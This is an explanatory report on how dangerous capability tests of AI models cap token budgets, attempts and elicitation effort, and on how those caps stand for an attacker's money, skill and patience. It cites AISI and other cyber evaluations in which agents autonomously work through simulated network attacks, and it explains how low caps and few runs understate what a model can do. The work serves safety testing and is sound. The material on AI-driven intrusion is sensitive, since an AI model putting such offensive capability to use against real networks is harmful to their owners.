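# How compute budgets, attempt counts and elicitation effort in dangerous capability tests stand in for an attacker's resources

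## What a test's limits assume about the attacker

A dangerous capability test measures how well an AI model can do work that would help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon. Developers and some government bodies run these tests before a model is released. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, found twelve developers that had published a safety policy by April 2026. In these policies, developers mostly promise to add safeguards, limit who can use a model, or keep it from the public if its measured ability crosses a certain line. A score that is too low can therefore lead a developer to release a model without the protections promised for its actual level of ability.

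Some dangerous capability tests are sets of questions or practical tasks that a computer marks. In others, experts play the attacker, or researchers compare people who have the model with people who only have a search engine. Limits on spending matter most in the practical tasks, where the model works alone, and the best measurements of the limits' effect come from cyber tasks.

### How an agent works through a task

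A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are fragments of words. It can't run a program or open a file on its own, so testers wrap it in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, some memory and a working loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a sealed-off computer and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. A model in a scaffold is called an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for people who build such tests, notes that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the model and the scaffold together. Readers can easily forget the scaffold when a score is published under the model's name alone.

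AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a typical cyber test in which an agent receives a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works on it alone over many steps. For example, a server might hold a secret string of characters, which testers call a flag. The agent scans the server, finds an outdated program, writes code to exploit it, gets an error and tries something else. Eventually it submits a string, and it passes an automatic check only if that string matches the flag.

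A run is one complete try of this kind, and it lasts until the agent succeeds, gives up or reaches a limit. The token budget is the most text that the model may read and write during a run. The scaffold repeatedly feeds the model the record of its earlier work, and that text counts each time, so a long run uses millions of tokens. Testers usually repeat the run from scratch several times, because the same model can find the flag once and miss it the next time. Each independent run counts as one attempt.

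A model can hand in many answers, or submissions, during one run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 999 per run. In half the runs of its main experiment, the software told the model whether each submission was right (correctness feedback). In the other half, the software confirmed only that it had received the submission.

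A larger exercise shows how much these choices affect the result. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In AISI's results from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had ten attempts at it, with up to 100 million tokens for each. The model finished the whole attack three times and completed 22 steps on average. In *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, AISI reports that no model it tested could finish on a budget below 30 million tokens. So with the same model, a tester who allowed one attempt would probably have recorded a failure, and a tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded only failures.

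### Four settings and the resources they stand for

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, gives the usual reasons for capping a test run's token budget, which are to keep tests affordable and comparable. But whoever sets a cap also assumes, usually without saying so, that a bigger budget wouldn't change the result much. That was mostly true of older models, which lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake, and kept failing in the same ways when given more tokens. Models released since about November 2025 make much better use of a long run.

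When a larger token budget would improve a model's score, capping the budget assumes a limit on what an attacker will spend. A score measured at two million tokens describes an attacker who also stops paying at two million tokens. Testers make similar assumptions when they decide how many attempts the model gets, how good its scaffold is, and whether to fine-tune it first (train it further on a chosen task or behaviour).

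| Setting | What the tester decides | Attacker resource it stands for | Whom a tight limit describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | How much text the model may read and write in one run | Money for compute | Someone who stops paying early |
| Number of attempts | How many independent runs the model gets at a task | Patience and tolerance of failure | Someone who tries once or twice and quits |
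| Scaffold | Which tools, memory and working loop surround the model | Engineering skill | Someone who uses whatever software is lying around |
| Fine-tuning | Whether to train the model further, and how much | Access to the model's weights, plus training skill | Someone who has to take the model as it comes |

Token budgets and attempts both draw on an attacker's compute. AISI explains that an attacker can put a given amount of compute into one long run, in which the agent has room to explore and repair its mistakes, or into several shorter ones, any of which might succeed. But extra attempts take more than money. A person who needs fifty tries has to persist through forty-nine failures, and against a live target each failure may set off an alarm, whereas a failed attempt in a test only uses up tokens.

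Skill is the scarce resource for building a scaffold or fine-tuning a model. Zhang sorts attackers into five levels of technical sophistication. Those at the first level type prompts into an existing interface. Those at the second run their own copy of a model, and those at the third build tools and automated workflows around it. Attackers change the weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, only at the fourth level, and those at the fifth invent new techniques. Fine-tuning also requires access. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model, but an attacker can fine-tune a closed model only if its developer offers that as a service.

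Improving an agent doesn't have to be expensive. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, an article on offensive cyber agents from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, puts the cost of eight hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, at about $36. It argues that the risk from a model grows with each additional way an attacker is free to improve the agent.

Elicitation is the general term for work that brings out a model's best performance. If a tester does too little of it, the test understates what the model can do, which is called under-elicitation.

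Zhang describes an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The four settings in the table cover only technical skill, money and, roughly, time. Zhang suggests that a tester can represent prior knowledge by giving the model hints for the steps the attacker could manage unaided. A laboratory is harder to represent. In a cyber test the agent can carry out the attack itself, but a biological weapon requires manual work, equipment and materials, which a bigger token budget doesn't supply. The analogy between a test's limits and an attacker's resources is therefore weaker for biology than for hacking.

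Real attackers can also have plenty of one resource and little of another. One of Zhang's examples is a small cell of home-grown extremists with little money and poor infrastructure, but with genuine expertise and a lot of time. A tester who labels them "low-resource actors" will probably cut the number of attempts along with the token budget, even though the group has time to make many attempts.

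Developers seldom give that much detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the companies' policies, gives one policy 75% for matching elicitation to that of likely attackers. In that policy, the company links the two clearly enough and lists some techniques, including fine-tuning. But it doesn't state what resources it thinks those attackers have, so an outsider can't check whether the techniques are sufficient.

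### The same model at two budgets

AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Suppose its developer has promised extra safeguards once a model's success rate on these tasks reaches 20%. The developer would add them if the testers used the larger budget, but would release the same model without them if the testers used the smaller one.

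Which score the company should act on depends on the attacker. In AISI's real tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's costs for its own tests were in a similar range, though a few of the hardest challenges came close to $100 a run. A cap of 2 million tokens therefore implies that a criminal group hoping to extort a large company would give up to save a few dollars, which isn't believable. Attacking a real target may well cost more than completing a test task. The group also has to pay for its failed attempts, so a better guide to its bill is the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. Even with these added costs, it's hard to think of a serious criminal whom the lower cap fits.

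The tester's budget seems to explain the lower cap better than the attacker's does. An evaluator has to run every task several times for each new model, and AISI says the expense comes from this repetition, since single runs are cheap. Because an attacker pays for only one job, a testing team that sets a limit to control its own costs can set it far below what an attacker would willingly spend, without making any judgement about attackers.

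### What a high budget and a low budget can show

The 5% is still useful because it measures something different from the 30%. McFadyen and colleagues write that results at the high end of the compute range indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at the low end indicate how accessible a capability is, including to people with few resources who want to misuse it. A government worried about a foreign intelligence service therefore needs the high-budget figure, but the low-budget figure is more relevant if the worry is a teenager with a prepaid card.

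Testers can get both from one set of runs by plotting a capability curve, which shows the success rate against the compute allowed. The curve reaches a plateau where more compute no longer raises the success rate much. If the curve is still climbing when the testers stop, the last score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, as AISI stresses.

If a model succeeds on a small budget, that is bad news about almost every attacker, because one with more money could do the same thing. A failure on a small budget is reassuring only about attackers who are short of money. On a very large budget, a failure is reassuring about nearly all attackers, while a success may concern only the few who could afford it. A tester can therefore raise an alarm with a small budget but needs a large one to give an all-clear. A failure is least informative under the conditions that McFadyen and colleagues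 observe in many current evaluations: a modest budget, one submitted answer and a single reported score.

Even an expensive test that finds no dangerous capability can miss one. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a plateau in performance can come from the set-up, for instance from a time limit or a scaffold that handles the model's memory badly, and an attacker with a better scaffold might get further. AISI also points out that budgets that were once prohibitive become affordable as the price per token falls. A result that at first worried only people concerned with intelligence services may therefore come to concern everyone else.

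AISI has switched off the developers' protective filters for cyber tests to measure what the models can do, but a member of the public with a normal account would meet those filters. The low-budget figure can therefore support the claim that "almost anyone could do this" only for people who can get around the filters or who have an open-weight model that comes without any.

The number of attempts raises the same problem. Evaluators often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Pass@1 corresponds to an attacker who tries once. Pass@k rises with k, so a tester can make a model look more or less capable by choosing a different k. Zhang comes to this problem after reading the twelve developers' policies, several of which describe the attacker only as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". His thesis contains no experiments and can't establish which k is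 correct. But it seems right in its main claim that a result can't be interpreted reliably unless the evaluator has said which attacker it concerns. Evaluators therefore need an attacker profile, a written statement of the assumed attacker's money, time, skill and access.

At $10 a run, a hundred attempts cost $1,000, which many criminals could raise, but far fewer could keep going after ninety-nine failed break-ins at a company that monitors its network. Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better reflects the time and money that a given attacker can sustain. An evaluator can't answer this if the policy's only description of the attacker is "well-resourced".

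## How a token budget changes what is measured

### When a run reaches its cap

Researchers have measured the effect of the token budget more closely than that of any other setting. During a run, the scaffold counts the tokens that the model reads and writes, and it stops the run when the total reaches the cap, however far the agent has got. If the agent hasn't found the flag by then, the run counts as a failure.

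An agent that reaches its token limit may have used the whole budget on a command that could never work, or it may have already broken into the server and needed only a few more steps. The run scores zero either way, and a reader who sees only the success rate can't tell which happened.

Token budgets that seem large run out quickly because the model re-reads the record of its work at every step. If the record averages 65,000 tokens over a run, a budget of 2.5 million tokens covers fewer than 40 steps, and a budget of 50 million covers roughly 750.

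Testers also measure budgets in different ways. McFadyen and colleagues count every token the tested model reads or writes, including its reasoning, but leave out the tokens of any second model that marks the answers. Other testers limit the number of turns (one message from the model and the reply it gets) or the elapsed time. To compare these limits with token budgets, McFadyen and colleagues checked how many tokens the model had used in their own runs when the published limit would have stopped it.

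A tester can't reliably infer from a capped score how many more runs would have succeeded with a larger budget. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), a paper on mathematical problems, gives the simplest formula for estimating this. If a fresh attempt succeeds with probability q within one block of compute, and each further block is another fresh chance, the probability of success after K blocks is 1 − (1 − q)^K. But an unfinished run may already contain a workable strategy that only needs more compute, so continuing it is different from starting again. The formula fails badly on the simulated network attack "The Last Ones". No model has finished it within 10 million tokens, so q for a block of that size is zero, and the formula predicts no successes for any number of blocks. Yet Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of its ten runs at 100 million tokens.

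### How a run outlasts the context window

A model's context window is the most text it can read at once. The smallest window among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested was 200,000 tokens. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the record fills that window after 100 steps. Because the model rereads the record at every step, it will have read about 10 million tokens in total by then, and most of a 50-million-token budget would go unused.

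Context compaction gets around this. In McFadyen and colleagues' set-up, it starts when the running record passes 130,000 tokens. The model summarises its earlier work, the scaffold replaces the earlier turns with that summary, and the run continues with a much shorter record. This can happen many times in one run.

The model can no longer see whatever the summary leaves out. If the summary omits a password that the agent found an hour earlier, the agent may have to find it again, or may never look for it. Some of the benefit of a large budget therefore depends on how well compaction works. An attacker wouldn't need much skill to get that benefit, though, since McFadyen and colleagues used the default compaction method in Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software.

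### Successes that come late

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular tried caps far above the usual ones. Each ran models released before November 2025 and models released that month on part of its own private collection of cyber tasks. AISI stopped its runs at 50 million tokens and Irregular at 1,000 turns. Both used some form of compaction. AISI reports that the recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. Older models also improved, but by less.

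About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI also found that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI's hypothetical model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds a little over 5 points. The next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per run, and the 5 after that another 100 million.

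If success follows this pattern, an attacker's advantage over the tester depends on the ratio of their budgets. In this example, an attacker with ten times the tester's budget scores about 18 points higher, whether the tester spent one dollar or a hundred. A small error in the assumed budget therefore has little effect on the result, but a test whose cap is too low by a factor of 25 misses most of what the model can do.

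AISI cautions that these results cover only cyber tasks, and that it did enough runs to show the effect but too few to estimate the success rates precisely. It also can't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. However, it notes that different models in the same type of scaffold benefited to different degrees, which suggests that the ability to use a long run depends at least partly on the model.

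### Why long tasks run out of tokens first

In its July 2026 work, AISI compared the tokens agents need for a task with the time a skilled person needs. It used 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. For each task, AISI took the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. These minimums followed a power law, growing in proportion to human time raised to an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. When the human time doubles, the agent therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, and a 20-hour task needs about 8 to 20 times as many as a one-hour task.

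A token cap affects long tasks more than short ones. An agent on a short task can explore, make mistakes and still finish within the cap, while an agent on a long task may run out of tokens even if it makes few mistakes. This helps to explain the steady rise with each doubling of the budget, because each increase brings longer tasks within reach.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a model may use more compute: the task is larger, or the model uses more on a task of the same size. For each task, AISI uses the successful attempt that took the least compute, which suggests that task size sets a minimum. If so, a cap below that minimum makes success almost impossible, and a cap slightly above it leaves little room for mistakes.

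AISI also offers a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. This is steeper than the fitted power law. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so even an exponent of 1.0 gives only a 60-fold increase in tokens, whereas the rule of thumb suggests roughly a thousandfold increase. The fitted exponent is the better guide, though it may be a little low, because tasks that no agent solved within the cap have no minimum to plot and are probably among those that need the most tokens.

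Human time is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on any single task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared token use with experts' ratings of difficulty on 500 software repair tasks and found a modest correlation (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 means identical order). Nearly 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The two results are compatible, because only three of the 500 tasks were rated at more than four hours, and a trend is harder to see over a narrow range of lengths. The paper also measured the tokens agents used, including wasted effort, rather than the fewest any agent needed to succeed.

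### The Last Ones

"The Last Ones" is the clearest example of a long task. Its simulated network, or cyber range, has about 20 computers in four sections. The agent has access to the network but no passwords. It has to explore, steal login details, move from machine to machine and finally take data from a protected database. AISI counts how many of the 32 steps the agent completes, so it can record partial progress. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

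The average number of steps completed shows partial progress that a count of full completions leaves out. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, with up to 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

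AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in six of ten attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found that this version's progress did level off before 100 million tokens, at a high average number of steps. The curve for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model in their comparison, also levelled off, but probably because the model couldn't get past the harder steps. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a model has nearly finished the task or that it's stuck.

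The range has no active defenders, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model needs at least 30 million tokens to finish it, and that figure is for attacking a small, weakly protected network from the inside. Nobody has shown how many more tokens a defended network would require, or whether more tokens would be enough.

### Time horizons at two budgets

Governments follow AI progress partly through time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model has an 80% chance of success. To estimate it, AISI assigns each cyber task an expert completion time, based partly on timed trials and partly on experts' guesses. It then fits a curve of success against task length and finds where the curve crosses 80%.

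A token cap shortens the time horizon because it mostly stops the longest tasks. In AISI's July results, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. For the most capable models, it rose from roughly two hours to 14.

The token budget also changes how fast AI capabilities appear to improve. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. A government that plans its defences using results from the smaller token budget may therefore overestimate how much time it has.

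The direction of these results is more certain than the exact number of hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, says that the longest task in the collection would take an expert 12 hours and that only six would take eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. In May, AISI thought that the newest models succeeded so often without the 2.5-million-token cap that their horizons were impossible to calculate. It produced its July figures with a statistical fit that limits extreme estimates.

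Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks every time within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the same cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. On the sixth task, then, the cap hid an ability that GPT-5.5 reliably has. The other results show that a strong model can sometimes complete a long task within the cap, which is hard to reconcile with a horizon of only two hours at the same budget.

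AISI deliberately keeps the cap low so it can compare models over several years without the newest ones scoring close to 100%. This works reasonably well for ranking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. When AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and more tasks, GLM-5.2 still matched the same models. But a cap can preserve the models' ranking and still be far too low to show what an attacker could do with any of them.

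### How a capability curve works

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues published the broadest study of token budgets. They ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity and added AISI's existing results from two cyber benchmarks, one covering ten models and the other five.

To draw a capability curve, they noted the token count at which each run first earned its final credited score. A run counts as zero below that token count and as its final score from there on. The curve's height at any budget is the average of these scores over all runs. Suppose a model makes five runs at a task, succeeding after 3 million, 12 million and 40 million tokens in three of them and failing in the other two. The curve rises to 20% at 3 million tokens, 40% at 12 million and 60% at 40 million.

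This method lets a tester estimate the score at every smaller budget from one set of expensive runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares attacking and defending agents, considers such comparisons the most credible because they apply a lower budget to the same runs. However, METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure ability, points out that a person plans differently for a day's work than for a week's, and that agents should ideally know their budget too. If an agent works slowly because it has 50 million tokens, its progress after 2 million may understate what it could do if told to hurry. The low end of a curve may therefore underestimate an attacker who has little money, though METR says the size of this effect is unclear.

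The method's curves also can never fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Such replacements happened most often on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. This scoring rule matters less in hacking, because an attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked.

McFadyen and colleagues test for a plateau by calculating the slope of the score at the token cap, in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They subtract the score at half the cap from the score at the cap and divide by log10(2), which is about 0.301. If success rises from 60% at 25 million tokens to 62% at a cap of 50 million, the slope is 2 ÷ 0.301, or about 6.6 points. They treat a slope below 1 point as a plateau.

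| Benchmark | Type of work | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain beyond usual budget | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber challenges | Finding a hidden flag | No single norm | 50 million | Not calculated | All ten |
| The Last Ones | Network attack | No single norm | 100 million | Not calculated | Three of five |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six |
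| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | One or two of six |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |

All ten models were still improving on the cyber challenges at 50 million tokens, so their scores on those challenges are only lower bounds on their capability.

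However, the 1-point threshold is quite sensitive, since it corresponds to a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget. The cyber challenges have 71 tasks with five runs each, or 355 runs per model, so two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to count as improvement. FrontierMath has only 12 tasks in this study, so a single late success is enough. A steep slope is good evidence that the cap is too low, but a slope close to 1 point may be due to luck. AISI is developing a related check, in which it raises the budget until a model stops solving new tasks.

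### Reach, reliability and efficiency

McFadyen and colleagues separate three reasons why a newer model can have a higher curve. Reach is the share of tasks the model solves in at least two independent runs, so that a single lucky success does not count. Reliability is how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve them.

On the cyber challenges, newer models improved in reach, reliability and efficiency. For tasks of average difficulty, the newest models reached about 49 percentage points more of the tasks than the oldest, according to the study's statistical model. On tasks within reach, their success rate was about 22 points higher, and they used about a quarter as many output tokens. Reach improved on all the other benchmarks and reliability on nearly all, but efficiency improved less consistently. On FrontierMath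 and Humanity's Last Exam, the newer models did not clearly use fewer tokens.

Greater reach lets a well-funded group use a newer model for jobs that an older one couldn't do at any price, while greater efficiency makes existing abilities affordable to people with less to spend. A test at only one token budget can't separate the two effects. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

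MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance eventually levels off in every period it examines, but the largest useful budget grows over time. A cap that was generous for last year's models may therefore be tight for this year's, so efficiency gains don't mean that testers can lower their caps.

### Where a bigger budget adds little

HealthBench is the clearest exception. Models answer medical questions without tools, and a second model grades the answers against criteria written by doctors. Raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points. AISI explains the small gain by arguing that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues are less sure, suggesting that the models may have lacked the knowledge, but that the grading or the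 scaffold could also have hidden an improvement.

The evidence doesn't show that biological weapons tests, many of which ask questions, can also do without large budgets. None of the seven benchmarks deals with biological weapons, and the models scored nearly 12 points higher with a larger budget on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions they also answered without tools. Part of this gain came from correctness feedback, but the models improved by about 8 points without it.

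Larger token budgets improved software results much more in AISI's tests than in those of McFadyen and colleagues, mainly because AISI started from a smaller budget. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues report gains of 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 1.3 on TerminalBench, but they started from the top of the range that testers already use, which is about 16 million tokens for SWE-Bench Pro and 7.3 million for TerminalBench. Most of the improvement comes below those budgets. The units probably differ too. AISI also reports a gain of 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, which is hard to reconcile with the 12 points in the other study unless AISI means a relative increase. A claim that more compute does or doesn't help is of little use without both the starting and the final budget.

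AISI acknowledges that the continued gains it found in cyber tasks may not appear in METR's results on software tasks. METR said in its original 2025 paper on time horizons that it had set token limits high enough for success rates to plateau. METR added in its 2026 review that a plateau score means nothing if scores never level off as the budget grows. When they do level off, a full curve of scores across budgets adds little to a single score at a reasonable budget.

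Larger token budgets help with some cyber work more than others. *Beyond Success Rate* found that agents on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, succeeded more often with larger budgets because they could explore for longer and recover from more mistakes. On a benchmark of defensive work, extra spending didn't meaningfully improve results, and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the highest score at a comparatively low cost. If this holds more widely, a large budget helps an attacker more than it helps a defender who uses the same model. However, this is only one comparison of two benchmarks, and the paper doesn't claim that spending never helps defenders.

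### Budgets for the newest models

Since the spring of 2026, 100 million tokens has been a common limit for the longest cyber tests. NIST, the American standards institute, reports that at this limit the open-weight model Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) also gave agents 100 million tokens per task, for problems in programming and machine learning. AISI mentions a test by the research group Epoch AI in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software, a job that would take a human engineer weeks.

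Many testers don't publish their limits. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on the seven benchmarks, including developers' own reports and public leaderboards. They found that 69% gave no token budget and 77% gave no time limit.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that involve real software and devices, with no weaknesses planted in advance. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest difficulty level. Irregular does not report a token or turn limit for these runs. The 86 successes are alarming whatever the limit was, but the failures at the highest level could mean either that the challenges are beyond the model or that the runs ended too soon.

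## What pass@k measures and how far it can be trusted

### From one attempt to many

A tester with compute to spare can give an agent longer runs or more of them. Pass@k measures the benefit of more runs. Suppose an agent has the same probability p of success each time it starts a task from scratch. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

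pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 99.4% chance in 100. A low success rate therefore gives little reassurance about an attacker who can keep trying.

The value of p depends on the whole test, not just the model. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, point out that a different resource limit or scoring rule gives a different p. If the token budget is too small for any run to finish the task, p is zero and extra attempts don't help.

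The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) excludes methods that learn from earlier failures, such as a model that repairs its code after reading an error message. An attacker who studies a failed run and rewrites the instructions may do better than pass@k suggests. But attempts can also fail for the same reason, such as the target's owner having already fixed the weakness. When that is possible, a hundred attempts raise the chance of success far less than a hundred independent ones would. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this loss a "correlation tax".

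Pass@k also counts a task as solved if any attempt worked, which assumes that somebody can tell which one. In hacking, a captured flag or a working login usually shows this. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that right answers are harder to identify in mathematics. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 83% to 98%, but automatic methods of choosing among the answers improved by less than one percentage point. Someone who asks a model about biology and can't check the answers may also struggle to pick out the right one.

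### Estimating pass@k from recorded runs

Testers don't know p. They have n runs, of which c succeeded. The obvious method is to put c/n into the formula in place of p, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show that this "plug-in" method gives answers that are too low on average. They introduced the estimator that most evaluators now use:

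estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs that all failed. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that k of the recorded runs, picked at random, contain no success. If fewer than k runs failed, every set of k runs includes a success, so the estimate is 1.

In NIST's tests, for example, the open-weight model Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. With n = 10, c = 1 and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 126 of them contain only failures, so the estimated pass@5 is 0.50. The plug-in method gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 0.41.

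The two answers differ because the plug-in method in effect draws runs with replacement. It can pick the same failed run several times and miss the one success. The estimator picks five different runs out of ten, so it includes the success half the time.

If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, its true pass@5 is 0.41. Averaged over all possible results of ten runs, the estimator gives 0.41 and the plug-in method gives 0.35. The plug-in method gives the right answer when a tester sees exactly one success, but there is a 35% chance of seeing none, in which case both methods give zero, and a smaller chance of seeing two or more. Chen and colleagues found that the gap between the methods doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k. In a dangerous capability test, the plug-in method therefore tends to make a model look safer than it is.

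An estimator that is right on average can still be far off in a single test. If one run in ten succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0.3% to 45%, which puts pass@5 between about 1% and 95%. The problem is worst when k is close to n. At k = n, the estimate for a task is 1 if any run succeeded and 0 if none did. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) therefore lists a reasonably large n relative to k as one of the estimator's assumptions. Chen and colleagues ran each task 200 times and reported pass@k only for k up to 100.

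They also found that the best sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's outputs are, depends on k. For one of their models, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because varied attempts are less likely to repeat the same mistake. A tester who measures p at the best temperature for one attempt and calculates pass@100 from it will underestimate the success rate of an attacker who chooses the best temperature for a hundred attempts.

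### The same average on different tasks

Evaluators usually publish a success rate averaged over many tasks, which doesn't determine pass@k. Two models can each succeed in 10% of runs and still have very different pass@10 scores. If one has a 10% chance on every task, its pass@10 is 65%. If the other always succeeds on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, its pass@10 is still 10%. A persistent attacker could use the first model against most targets. Retrying doesn't help with the second model, which succeeds on the first attempt against the right kind of target and never succeeds against others.

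Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. The main model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each and 70% with a hundred. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 97% with ten attempts. Its success rates on three of the problems were 90%, 17% and 0.5%. At a success rate of 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that all hundred attempts fail.

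Putting the average success rate across tasks into the pass@k formula overstates how many tasks repeated attempts will solve, as *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) notes for repeated security tests. The correct method is to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results.

Variation between tasks can even reverse the ranking of two models as the number of attempts grows. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical set of three tasks on which one method succeeds 0.1%, 70% and 90% of the time, and another 5%, 10% and 25%. With one attempt per task, the averages are 53% and 13%. With 20 attempts, they are 67% and 84%. If these were two AI models, a tester who ranked them by pass@1 would misjudge which was more dangerous in the hands of an attacker who can make 20 attempts.

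### What zero successes can rule out

A tester who sees no successes will naturally report 0%, and the estimator agrees for every k up to n. But an agent with a small chance of success will often fail ten times in a row. To find how large that chance could be, set the probability of ten failures equal to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If the true success rate were above 26%, ten runs would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. Ten failures therefore rule out rates above 26% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. McFadyen and colleagues ran each of their cyber challenges five times, and five failures rule out only rates above 45% at the same confidence.

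The bound becomes useless when the attacker has more attempts than the tester. After n failed runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on pass@k is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). If k equals n, this is 95%. If the tester made 10 runs and the attacker makes 100, it is above 99.99%, so the attacker could still be almost certain to succeed.

How many failures would be enough? Suppose the tester wants to exclude a chance above 5% that an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts. The highest pass@k still possible must then be no more than 5%:

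1 − 0.05^(k/n) ≤ 0.05

Rearranging gives 0.05^(k/n) ≥ 0.95. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ k × ln(0.05) / ln(0.95), which is about 58.4 × k. The tester therefore needs roughly 58 runs, all of them failures, for every attempt the attacker may make. A tester who tolerates a higher risk needs far fewer runs.

| Highest acceptable chance of success in k attempts | Failed runs needed per attempt | For k = 1 | For k = 10 | For k = 100 |
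|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5 | 44 | 433 |
| 20% | 13.4 | 14 | 135 | 1,343 |
| 10% | 28.4 | 29 | 285 | 2,844 |
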